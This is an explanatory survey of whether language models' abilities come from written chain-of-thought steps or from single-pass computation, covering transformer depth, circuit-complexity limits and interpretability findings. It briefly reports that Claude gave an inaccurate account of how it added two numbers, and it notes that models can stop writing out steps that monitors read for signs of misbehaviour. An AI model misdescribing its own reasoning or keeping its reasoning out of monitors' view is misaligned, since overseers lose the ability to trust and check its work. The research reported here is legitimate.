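# Step-by-step reasoning or single-pass computation: what drives the abilities of language models

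## How a transformer computes in parallel and in series

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, the software around the network picks one of these tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. Nearly all leading models use the same basic design, the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

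A language model can answer a problem immediately, doing all the work inside the network, or it can first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT). Models do much better on many hard problems when they write out the steps first. Researchers disagree about how much of a model's ability comes from the written steps and how much from the computation inside the network. The disagreement depends on the distinction between work that a machine can do all at once and work that it has to do in order.

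### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers, and it produces one token. Given the prompt "29 + 57 =", the model first converts the equals sign into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer). This vector contains no information about the digits, so a model that turned it straight into a prediction could use only statistics about what tends to follow an equals sign. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analysed this zero-layer case in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, giving the example that such a model can capture that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

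Each layer starts with attention, which moves information between positions. The model computes a query from the vector at the equals sign, and a key and a value from the vector at every position up to and including that one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value gets, and the equals sign receives the weighted sum of the values. In symbols this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. Several attention heads do this in parallel, so one might fetch the 9 and the 7 while another fetches the 2 and the 5. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to the vector, so it accumulates what the model has computed at that position. After the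 last layer, the model converts the vector at the equals sign into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If training has gone well, the tokens for 86 score highest.

A transformer layer processes all positions of the prompt at the same time. Older recurrent networks could not do this. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a recurrent network needs its state at one token before it can compute its state at the next, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps. Vaswani and colleagues report that an attention layer needs a constant number of sequential operations, whatever the length of the text. But attention compares positions in pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the length.

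The layers run in a fixed order because each needs the output of the one below. A computation that cannot start until an earlier one has finished is a serial step, and serial depth is the length of the longest chain of such steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) equates depth with the time a computation would take with a separate processor for every operation. A forward pass contains many operations that can run at the same time and relatively few that must run in sequence. Its depth does not increase for harder questions. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), for example, passes every prompt through 96 layers, whether the question is about the capital of France or the product of two ten-digit numbers. The layer count is only a rough measure of serial depth, because each layer contains several serial operations.

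### Why writing lengthens the chain

Suppose a useful intermediate result appears in layer 60 at the tenth token. Layer 61 can use it at that token and at every later one. Layer 5 cannot use it, even at later tokens, because layer 5 draws only on what layer 4 produced. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent this as a grid, with layers stacked vertically and tokens running left to right, in which information can move up or right but never down. A result that first appears in the top layer can affect later computation only by influencing which token is chosen. That token then enters the bottom layer in the next pass, and all the layers can process it.

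Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps in a standard transformer must pass through the written text, which acts as a working memory. For example, a 96-layer model that writes 100 tokens before a one-token answer makes 101 passes, so its longest serial chain can pass through up to 9,696 layers.

Each token carries little information, though. The original transformer had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German, so one token could carry at most about 15 bits, while each internal vector held 512 numbers. Later tokens can also attend to the vectors behind earlier ones, but only from higher layers, so this adds no depth. Looped architectures loosen the limit by running some layers several times before producing a token. Press reports say that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September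 2026, uses one, but OpenAI had not confirmed this when the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka reviewed the evidence that month.

### Eight hops in three rounds

A problem with many steps does not necessarily need many serial steps. For example, suppose a table maps each of eight items to another item, and the task is to start at item 1 and name the item reached after eight hops.

A model that writes out its reasoning can look up one hop at a time: 4, 7, 2, 6, 3, 8, 5, 2. It reaches the answer, 2, after eight lookups, each of which depends on the result of the one before.

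A parallel method first builds a table of two-hop jumps for every item at once, without using the starting point. To do this, it looks up where each item leads and then where that leads. Combining the two-hop table with itself in the same way gives four-hop jumps, and combining the four-hop table with itself gives eight-hop jumps.

| Item | 1 hop (given) | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
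| 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The row for item 1 now shows that eight hops from 1 lead to 2, because four hops from 1 lead to 6 and four hops from 6 lead to 2. This method took three sequential rounds, while the written method took eight sequential lookups. This method also filled in 24 new entries, so it did more work in less time. For 1,024 hops, it would take ten rounds, while the written method would take 1,024 lookups.

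The shortcut works because steps in the middle of the chain can be combined before the starting point is known. Complexity theorists have identified some problems that probably have no such shortcut.

Transformers can learn this method. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a version that uses a string of letters instead of the table. One hop goes from a letter to its most recent earlier occurrence, and then to the letter that followed it there. In the string "baebcabebdea", one hop from the final "a" reaches "b" and two hops reach "c". They proved that a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers can make k hops, so five layers are enough for eight hops. Then they trained small models on strings of 100 letters. Four-layer models could make up to four hops, five-layer models up to eight and six-layer models up to sixteen, and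 their attention patterns closely matched intermediate results from the proof. They also proved that a one-layer transformer using CoT needs at least k written tokens for k hops, unless it is very wide. The small models were trained only on hops, so the experiment shows what the architecture can learn, but not whether a general language model learns the same method from ordinary text.

### From scratchpads to reasoning models

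Researchers first had models write out steps because models answering in a single pass did poorly at tasks such as long addition. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed part of the problem to fixed depth, because a model that must answer in one pass cannot use more computation on a harder problem. They trained models to fill in a "scratchpad" before answering. For 29 + 57, the model adds 9 and 7, writes down 6 and carries 1, then adds 2, 5 and 1 to get 8. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, models with a scratchpad could add some nine- and ten-digit numbers, and larger models did so more reliably. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on these longer sums. A scratchpad also helped a model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) evaluate polynomials after seeing four examples, raising its accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1%.

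The following year, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) described a method that needed no training. The prompt included eight worked examples with their reasoning written out, and the model imitated the format. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models. Problems that take a single step showed tiny gains or small losses. Models well below about 100 billion parameters did not benefit, and they wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense.

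Developers then began to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. In this method, a model makes many attempts, and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the company's first convincing results to mid-2023. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes its training method in detail. The company's R1-Zero model made 16 attempts at each question and earned reward for a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning between set markers. The reward did not depend on what the reasoning contained. During training, responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It is hard to tell how much of that gain came from changes to the network and how much from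 longer reasoning, because training changed both together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still describes the company's reasoning models as trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before they respond.

### What the disagreement is about

Debates about chain of thought tend to merge three questions that have separate answers.

The number of serial steps a problem needs depends on the problem and on how much work the solver can do in parallel. For example, a solver can follow eight hops through a table in three rounds if it updates all the entries in parallel, because each round doubles the number of hops each entry covers. Watching a model write out many steps therefore doesn't show that the problem requires them, since the model may have used a slower method than necessary.

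Whether the serial steps have to be written as text depends on the model's architecture. A 96-layer model runs a fair number of operations in sequence in a single pass without writing anything, and a looped model can run more. Steps that are written as text don't have to be tidy prose. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, and when DeepSeek-AI later added a reward for keeping to one language, performance dropped slightly. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks that require a model to think out loud (necessity) from tasks where it tends to write out steps it could have done internally (propensity). The difference matters to anyone who reads the text for signs of misbehaviour, because a model can more easily stop writing out steps that it doesn't need to write.

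Some people say that a model which answers without visible steps is only "pattern-matching", which can mean that it recalls the answer from its training examples or that it computes the answer in parallel. In the table example, recall would mean that the model had seen this exact table in training and stored the number 2. That is conceivable for eight items, because there are about 5.8 million tables in which no item leads to itself, each with eight starting points. For 20 items there are roughly 4 × 10²⁵ such tables, and no model could store all the answers. Nye and colleagues suggested that a large transformer might in effect memorise the solutions for all inputs up to a certain size. A giant lookup table is also a very shallow computation, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude circuits of exponential size from their definition of depth.

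Composing the table with itself, by contrast, works on new tables. Recall cannot explain the hop experiments of Sanford and colleagues either, because their four-letter alphabet allows about 10⁶⁰ strings of 100 letters, far too many to memorise. Even literal pattern matching can be a general procedure. Elhage and colleagues identified "induction heads", attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. This rule runs in a single pass and works just as well on strings that never occurred in training. A correct answer without written steps is therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless the question, or something close to it, was in the training data.

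Researchers hold three broad views on whether language models' abilities come from step-by-step reasoning or single-pass computation. One is that written, step-by-step reasoning is essential for solving hard problems, because a single pass is too shallow for them. Another is that models' abilities come mostly from the single pass, and the written steps mainly draw out or report abilities the network already has. A third is that the balance depends on the task, with written steps mattering most when a problem requires a long chain of dependent steps that has no parallel shortcut. In September 2026, Pachocki gave some support to each of the first two views, writing that much of a model's capability comes from verbalized reasoning, but that OpenAI's models are also becoming "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all".

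## The case that written, step-by-step reasoning does the work

The main argument that step-by-step reasoning is essential comes from proofs about the transformer architecture. Theorists have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only a limited class of problems in one pass, and that this limit goes away if the transformer can write enough intermediate tokens first. If problems people care about fall outside that class, the model needs written steps to solve them. Because the limit comes from the architecture, it holds however developers train the model.

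### The class TC0

The limit comes from the theory of circuits. A circuit takes a string of bits and passes them through gates, each of which computes one bit from the bits wired into it. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The wiring contains no loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth, the circuit version of serial depth, is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length n.

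TC0 contains the problems that such a family can solve when the depth stays constant as n grows and the size grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Gates may have any number of inputs and may compute AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. MAJORITY gates let the circuits count and compare. Without them, the class is called AC0, which is strictly smaller because no AC0 family can compute the majority of n bits. Even at constant depth, TC0 circuits can add a long list of numbers, multiply two long numbers or sort a list.

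Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier proof that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC0. The proof assumes that the model has a fixed number of layers and stores each number in about log n bits, where n is the number of tokens. That is enough precision to record a position in the text or to spread attention evenly over all of it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey such results and explain that the usual method is to build a small circuit for each part of the transformer and join the circuits.

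Most operations in a layer, such as comparing one query with one key or running the feed-forward network at one position, take in only a few numbers. If those numbers have c·log₂ n bits in total, there are only n^c possible inputs. A circuit can store the answers in a table with n^c rows and check all the rows at once, which takes a few levels of gates regardless of n.

Attention also has to add up n weighted values, one from each position. There are far too many possible combinations for a table, but MAJORITY gates can count, and circuits built from them can add n numbers in a constant number of levels.

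One layer of the transformer therefore becomes a circuit of constant depth. A model with L layers becomes a circuit L times as deep, which is still constant depth because L does not grow with n. Repeating the parts for every position and pair of positions multiplies the size by at most about n², so the size remains polynomial.

The result depends on how precisely the model is assumed to store numbers. With unlimited precision it could do much more, but no hardware allows that. With a constant number of bits per number it can do less, since it cannot even divide its attention evenly over a very long text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that constant-precision transformers answering in one pass can solve only problems in AC0.

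### Problems that probably lie outside TC0

Suppose five different cups stand in a row, and each line of a text gives an instruction for rearranging them. The task is to name the order after n instructions. A person would keep track of the current order and update it line by line. Computer scientists call a device that works this way a finite automaton. It has a fixed number of states (here the 120 possible orders), reads one symbol at a time and changes state accordingly. The sets of strings that finite automata can recognise are called regular languages. Following a variable through a program, or an object through a story, is a similar task.

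The cup problem is complete for the class NC1, whose circuits use two-input gates and whose depth can grow with log n. "Complete" means every other problem in NC1 reduces to it. If TC0 circuits could solve the cup problem, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, and most theorists believe they differ.

The cup problem has a parallel shortcut, much like the table of hops. A solver can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs, and finish in about log₂ n rounds for n instructions. The number of rounds is small, but it grows with the input, while the number of layers is fixed.

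Other problems look harder still. Deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links is complete for NL, a class that contains NC1. Computing the output of a given circuit and working out what follows from a list of simple if-then rules are both complete for P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Theorists expect that P-complete problems can't be solved in anywhere near log n rounds.

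### What each amount of writing adds

Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 paper treats the length of a chain of thought as a resource, like time or memory. It compares transformers with Turing machines, the standard theoretical model of a computer that works one step at a time. A transformer that writes t tokens can do anything that a Turing machine can do in t steps. In the other direction, a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's work in roughly t² + n² steps. Together with a later result by Li and colleagues on short chains, this gives a ladder:

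| Tokens written for an input of n tokens | If n = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log₂ n | 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | 1,000 | All regular languages, including the cup problem, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Routes through one-way networks as well |
| Any fixed power of n | No single limit | Exactly the problems in P |

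The second row may be surprising, because a model that writes ten tokens before its answer runs through all its layers eleven times. In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal left open the possibility of a small gain from such short chains, which Li and colleagues later ruled out. Their result holds because a short chain can take relatively few forms. With a vocabulary of v tokens, a chain of log₂ n tokens has v^(log₂ n) possible forms, which equals n^(log₂ v), a fixed power of n. A circuit of polynomial size can examine all of them in parallel, checking whether each token is the one the model would have written at that point. Only the true chain passes. A chain of n tokens has vⁿ possible forms, which is too many for a circuit of polynomial size to check this way.

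At the top of the hierarchy, the transformer imitates a Turing machine by writing one token per machine step. A Turing machine moves a reading head along a tape of symbols, and at each step it may change the symbol under the head and move left or right. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. The transformer has no tape, so it must work out which symbol the head is now reading. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that it adds up all earlier movements to find the head's position, looks for the most recent step at which the head was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote at that step.

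Even that lookup is difficult because attention computes averages, so a head position of 3 appears as 3/10 at the tenth token and as 3/7 at the seventh, and the two don't match. Merrill and Sabharwal solved this with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a vector to a fixed length. They define φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y). Dividing x and y by the same number leaves the vector's direction unchanged, so φ(3/10, 1/10) = φ(3/7, 1/7) = φ(3, 1). Two such vectors have an inner product of exactly 1 if they represent the same number and less than 1 otherwise, so attention can find the match.

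The construction assumes an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. It also assumes a slightly more flexible normalisation than real models use. The upper limits hold without these changes. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that running a large model a polynomial number of times is likely to be impractical. For example, at n = 1,000, a chain of n² tokens is a million tokens long.

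### One written token for each gate

Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion more directly. They proved that a transformer can compute anything a circuit of size T can if it writes about T tokens, even with a constant number of layers, constant precision and vectors whose length grows only with log n.

The model writes the gates' outputs one at a time, in an order that puts each gate after the ones that feed it. For each gate, attention fetches the input bits from earlier in the text, and the feed-forward network combines them. For example, given the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₃) with inputs 1, 0 and 0, the model writes 0 for the AND gate, 1 for the NOT gate and 1 for the OR gate, and the last bit is the answer. Fetching two bits and combining them takes the same few layers however deep the circuit is, so the model can evaluate deeper circuits by writing more steps instead of using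 more layers.

This result matches the ladder only approximately, because Li and colleagues allow a different circuit for each input length. With polynomially many tokens, their transformers therefore reach P/poly, a class that contains P and some problems outside it.

The number of tokens required depends on the circuit's size, so writing out the steps can be very wasteful. A circuit with a million gates arranged in 20 levels would take a million tokens by this method, although a network with enough layers and width could evaluate it in one pass. Written steps are worthwhile when a circuit is deep and narrow.

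Li and colleagues also trained transformers of various depths on four tasks, with and without a chain of thought. One task was modular addition, which lies in TC0. As the theory predicts, transformers could learn it without a chain of thought. A single layer was enough for the simplest version, deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The other tasks were composing permutations (the cup problem), repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder, and computing the output of a circuit. On these three, transformers without a chain of thought needed a very large number of layers or failed completely, while transformers with a chain of thought needed only a few layers to succeed.

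Written steps helped much more on the three tasks that theorists consider serial than on modular addition, which suggests that they do more than give the model extra text to work with. But one of the three, composing permutations, takes only about log₂ n rounds, so a moderately deep network could do it in one pass. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for evaluating circuits, another of the three.

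### What depth, width and writing each buy

Developers can also give a model more computation by adding layers or by widening it (using longer internal vectors). In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) compared these options with writing more tokens. They studied looped transformers in which the number of loops grows with log₂ n.

That small amount of extra depth is enough to recognize every regular language. The transformer combines neighbouring parts of the input in pairs, as in the shortcut for the cup problem. In this construction, an ordinary transformer, with separate weights in each layer, needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for an input of length n, so doubling the length adds four layers.

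Logarithmic depth is also enough to determine which points in a network of n points are connected by a route. After ℓ rounds, the transformer has computed, for every pair of points i and j, whether a route of at most 2^ℓ links joins them. In the next round it checks for a midpoint k with known routes from i to k and from k to j, which doubles the maximum route length it can detect. The construction uses 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers and requires n³ blank padding tokens after the input, so that each triple of points can be processed at its own token.

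A transformer that writes only log₂ n tokens stays within TC0, so it cannot solve either problem if the standard conjectures hold. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore conclude that adding depth is more efficient than writing more tokens for problems that can be solved with logarithmic depth.

Width is a much worse substitute. A transformer with a fixed number of layers provably stays inside TC0 even if its width, or the number of padding tokens, grows as any fixed power of n. In circuit terms, widening adds gates at each level, so the model can do more in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen the longest chain of gates.

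The researchers tested this on the cup problem, using only the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. They trained each transformer on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements, and it had to give the combined result after each rearrangement. They recorded how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate. In one group of models, they varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers and kept the width at 512. In the other, they varied the width from 128 to 1,024 and kept the depth at 6 layers.

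For the first group, the fitted line was d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, where d is the number of layers and n is the length the model could handle. Doubling the length required about five more layers, close to the four in the theoretical construction. For the second group, the line was n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7, where w is the width, so each doubling of the width added only about seven rearrangements to the length the model could handle.

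By these formulas, a model with 6 layers and a width of 512 can handle about 23 rearrangements, and one with 24 layers and the same width can handle about 310. A 6-layer model would need a width of several hundred trillion to reach 310. That figure is an extrapolation far beyond the widths in the experiment, so it shows only how steeply the required width grows.

When a problem branches, the number of layers a deep network needs also differs from the number of tokens a shallow one must write. In *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025) studied questions built from smaller questions, such as which US state has the lowest highest mountain. A solver must first find the highest mountain in each state, but can do this for all the states at once. They proved that a transformer with L − 1 layers can answer any question of this kind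 whose tree of sub-questions has depth L, because each layer answers all the sub-questions at one level. A shallow transformer can also answer a question with n parts if it writes about n tokens, but not if it writes only about log n.

The written method lets one model of nearly constant size handle questions of any depth. But even with unlimited parallel hardware, it takes about n steps, while the deep model takes L steps. Yehudai and colleagues conclude that neither method is strictly better.

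### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues extended the argument from transformers to machine learning in general in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025). They call a problem "inherently serial" if it requires a sequence of dependent steps that cannot be run efficiently in parallel. Their examples are mathematical reasoning, simulating physical systems and making sequences of decisions. They hypothesize that progress on such problems requires more serial computation, and that adding parallel computation cannot replace it. They also argue that diffusion models cannot solve inherently serial problems, even though these models refine their output over many rounds.

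The hypothesis is about serial steps of any kind, which extra layers or loops can also supply, so it supports written reasoning only for models with a fixed number of layers.

The examples are also broad. Mathematical reasoning includes checking a finished proof, and a checker can examine all the lines in parallel, comparing each with the earlier lines it depends on. Finding the proof may be much more serial. Whether a subject such as mathematics is inherently serial therefore depends on the task, and the complexity theorems cover only precisely defined problems.

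### The unproved conjectures

Two parts of the argument have full proofs. One-pass transformers of limited precision can solve only problems in TC0, and transformers with polynomially long chains can solve every problem in P. But nobody has proved that P is larger than TC0, and Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed that question as open in August 2026. If the two classes were equal, a wide enough transformer with a fixed number of layers could in principle solve every problem in P without writing any steps.

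That would astonish most theorists, but recent events give some reason for caution about standard conjectures. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held, roughly, that every algorithm for a central logic puzzle takes exponential time. Researchers had based many other results on it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the refutation lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. He raised it to 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson 2026) after both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, a version of the P versus NP conjecture for circuits that add and multiply.

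That proof does not settle the conjectures behind the transformer results. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity blog, 24 November 2026) that the proof offers no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, because circuits that can only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary ones.

Li and colleagues' result for constant-precision transformers does not depend on an unproven conjecture, because theorists have proved that composing permutations of five objects lies outside AC0. These models cannot solve the problem at every input length n in one pass, but they can if they write about n tokens. Part of this gap comes from the low precision, though. Such models also cannot take a majority vote over a long input in one pass, which is a problem of counting more than of serial reasoning.

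Chen, Peng and Wu proved a stronger unconditional result in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024). They studied function composition, in which the input describes several functions and the model must apply them one after another. As Yehudai and colleagues summarise the result, the paper proves that decoders, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, are strictly weaker at this task with L layers than with L + 1. A decoder with too few layers can compensate only if its width grows as a power of the input length. The paper also proves that a chain of thought gives an advantage on some tasks.

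The theorem covers decoders but not encoders, whose tokens can attend in both directions. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that a similar result for encoders would imply new limits on ordinary circuits, which would be a breakthrough. Nearly all current language models are decoders, so this restriction matters little in practice. The condition on width matters more, because a large model's vectors are thousands of numbers long. The theorem establishes that a model with too few layers needs extra width to compensate, but it does not show that current models lack that width.

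### Inputs of limited length

TC0 is defined over inputs that grow without limit, but a real model has a fixed number of layers and a maximum input length. A problem can therefore lie outside TC0 and still be solvable in one pass for every input the model will ever receive.

Merrill and Sabharwal's formula for regular languages guarantees that 32 layers are enough for strings of 64 tokens, and 80 layers for strings of 262,144. (Their introduction gives 107 and about 440,000, which leaves out the formula's rounding.) The trained models exceeded the guarantee, which for 24 layers is only 16 tokens, compared with about 310 from the experiment. So for tasks like tracking cups, fixed depth need not stop a large model from answering in one pass.

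The figures for finding routes in networks are less impressive than they look, because the obstacle is the amount of parallel work rather than the number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers would be enough to find routes among 2.1 billion points, and they describe such limits as practically unbounded. But their construction needs n³ padding tokens for n points, or about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion points. Even the 128 points they give for a 32-layer model would require about two million.

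Theoretical limits on short chains of thought also apply less strictly at realistic sizes. The proof that log₂ n written tokens add nothing for an input of n tokens relies on checking every possible chain in parallel. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an input of 1,000, there are 10⁵⁰ chains of ten tokens. The number of chains grows only polynomially with input length, which the theory allows, but no machine could check 10⁵⁰ of them, so ten written tokens may well help a real model.

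Defenders of the serial view can reply that the generous limits apply only to problems with a logarithmic shortcut. Merrill and Sabharwal note that for P-complete problems, even depth growing as a power of log n would not be enough, unless all of P has fast parallel algorithms. Evaluating a circuit that is 10,000 gates deep takes 10,000 steps by the obvious method. A model with a hundred layers cannot carry out these steps one by one in a single pass, but it can work through them in writing. The theorems do not rule out a shortcut for a computation of that particular length, but nobody has reason to expect one.

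They can also reply that the layer counts describe a transformer that uses all its layers for reasoning. But a language model must use some of them to parse the question, recall facts and choose its wording. Nobody has derived how many layers that leaves for a chain of reasoning, so the number has to be measured.

### What exists and what training finds

The theorems are about whether suitable weights exist. If no weights let a transformer solve a problem, training can't find them, so the limits apply to trained models too, at least for long enough inputs. But training may not find the weights that make a transformer imitate any Turing machine, even though they exist, so a model could write thousands of tokens and get little serial computation out of them.

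Experiments show that training can find solutions of the kind the theory describes. In Li and colleagues' experiments, shallow transformers learned to use a chain of thought to solve tasks they could not solve without one. In Merrill and Sabharwal's, the depth that models needed closely followed the predicted logarithm. However, both groups trained models from scratch on a single artificial task with plentiful data, while a general language model learns from text in which long chains of permutations are rare.

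Early evidence also came from general models. In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal cited research in which GPT-4's accuracy fell as problems required deeper computation. The serial view predicts this decline, but so does the simpler explanation that errors accumulate over many steps. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 50 steps without an error only about 36% of the time, whether or not it writes them out. The decline therefore does not on its own show that the network has too few layers.

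The limits also concern the worst case, because theorists count a problem as solved only if the transformer is right on every input of every length. A model that is right on most of the inputs people give it may be using a method that fails on the rest, and trained transformers sometimes learn such shortcuts. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe connecting the formal results to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field.

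## The case that the single pass does the work

Trained transformers often answer correctly without going through the steps a person would use, and researchers have drawn two opposite conclusions from this. One is that a single pass computes a great deal, including short chains of dependent steps, so the written text adds less than it seems to. The other is that models mostly match problems to patterns from their training data, and that their written reasoning is also pattern matching. Both conclusions make the written steps less important, but the first implies that models can do more than their text shows, while the second implies that they will fail on unfamiliar problems.

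### Shortcuts for step-by-step machines

A finite automaton, such as the one that tracks the order of a row of cups, seems to need one step for each symbol it reads. Its state after symbol t is q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t), where σ_t is the symbol and δ is the rule for changing state. A transformer could do the same with one layer per update, but then 100 symbols would take 100 layers.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, asked how few layers could do the same work. They call a transformer a shortcut if it gives the right state at every position and its depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. They proved that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. This shortcut combines neighbouring instructions in pairs, as in the cup problem.

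Many automata have much shallower shortcuts. To decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, the step-by-step method flips a bit at every 1. A transformer can get the answer in one layer. Attention averages over the whole string to get the number of 1s, and the feed-forward network checks whether that number is odd.

Another example is a walker in a corridor of four cells, who starts in cell 1 and stays put when told to walk into a wall. The instructions right, right, right, right, left, left take the walker to cells 2, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 2. The shortcut finds the last time the walker was against a wall and counts the moves since then. Here the walker was last against a wall in cell 4, after the fourth instruction, and the two moves left since then lead to cell 2. With one small addition to the standard design, two layers are enough for this, however long the corridor or the list of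 instructions. Liu and colleagues found attention heads in a trained model that located the last contact with a wall.

How many layers a shortcut needs depends on the automaton's algebraic structure. Krohn and Rhodes showed in 1965 that any finite automaton can be broken into simple parts, much as a whole number can be factored into primes. If the only parts are counters that wrap around and memory cells that hold a value until a symbol resets them, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. An automaton that tracks the order of four cups meets this condition, but one that tracks five does not, so its shortcut probably needs more layers as the input grows. Even a fixed number of layers may still be large, because the number guaranteed to be enough grows a little faster than the square of the number of states, and four cups have 24 possible orders.

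Models can also learn shortcuts through ordinary training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols. Each model was trained on at most a million strings, while there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, so memorisation could not work. For every automaton, including the one for five cups, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new strings. More complex automata needed more layers, and results varied widely between runs.

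These shortcuts broke easily. A model that learned to count 1s in strings that were about half 1s became less accurate when that share changed, probably because it had not learned which unfamiliar totals were odd. Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. A recurrent network, which updates its state one symbol at a time, stayed perfectly accurate in both tests, as did a transformer that wrote down each state and gave more weight to recent tokens. Transformers without written steps also did worse than recurrent networks when the training data showed only a few of the intermediate states, and ordinary text shows few of them. A single pass can therefore replace a long series of written steps, but the method the model learns may work only on inputs like those in training.

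### Tracing the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for internal steps in the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A model's neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. This network uses 30 million "features", each active on few inputs and often matching a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features raised or lowered the activity of others. The graph describes the second network, so they tested it by suppressing or activating the same features in Claude itself and observing how the output changed.

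When Claude was given the prompt "36+59=", two paths ran in parallel inside it. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other found only the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they gave 95. Neither path carried a 1 from the ones column to the tens, which is the serial part of the school method. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method.

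The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text that contained no written sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. Claude correctly predicted the volume's year as 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Claude was therefore adding, not recalling a stored pairing of journal volumes with years, which the swap would not have affected.

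In the second case, Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which takes two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered Sacramento. The answer therefore depended on an intermediate result that did not appear in the text. But the graph also contained direct links from Dallas to Austin, so a remembered association contributed too.

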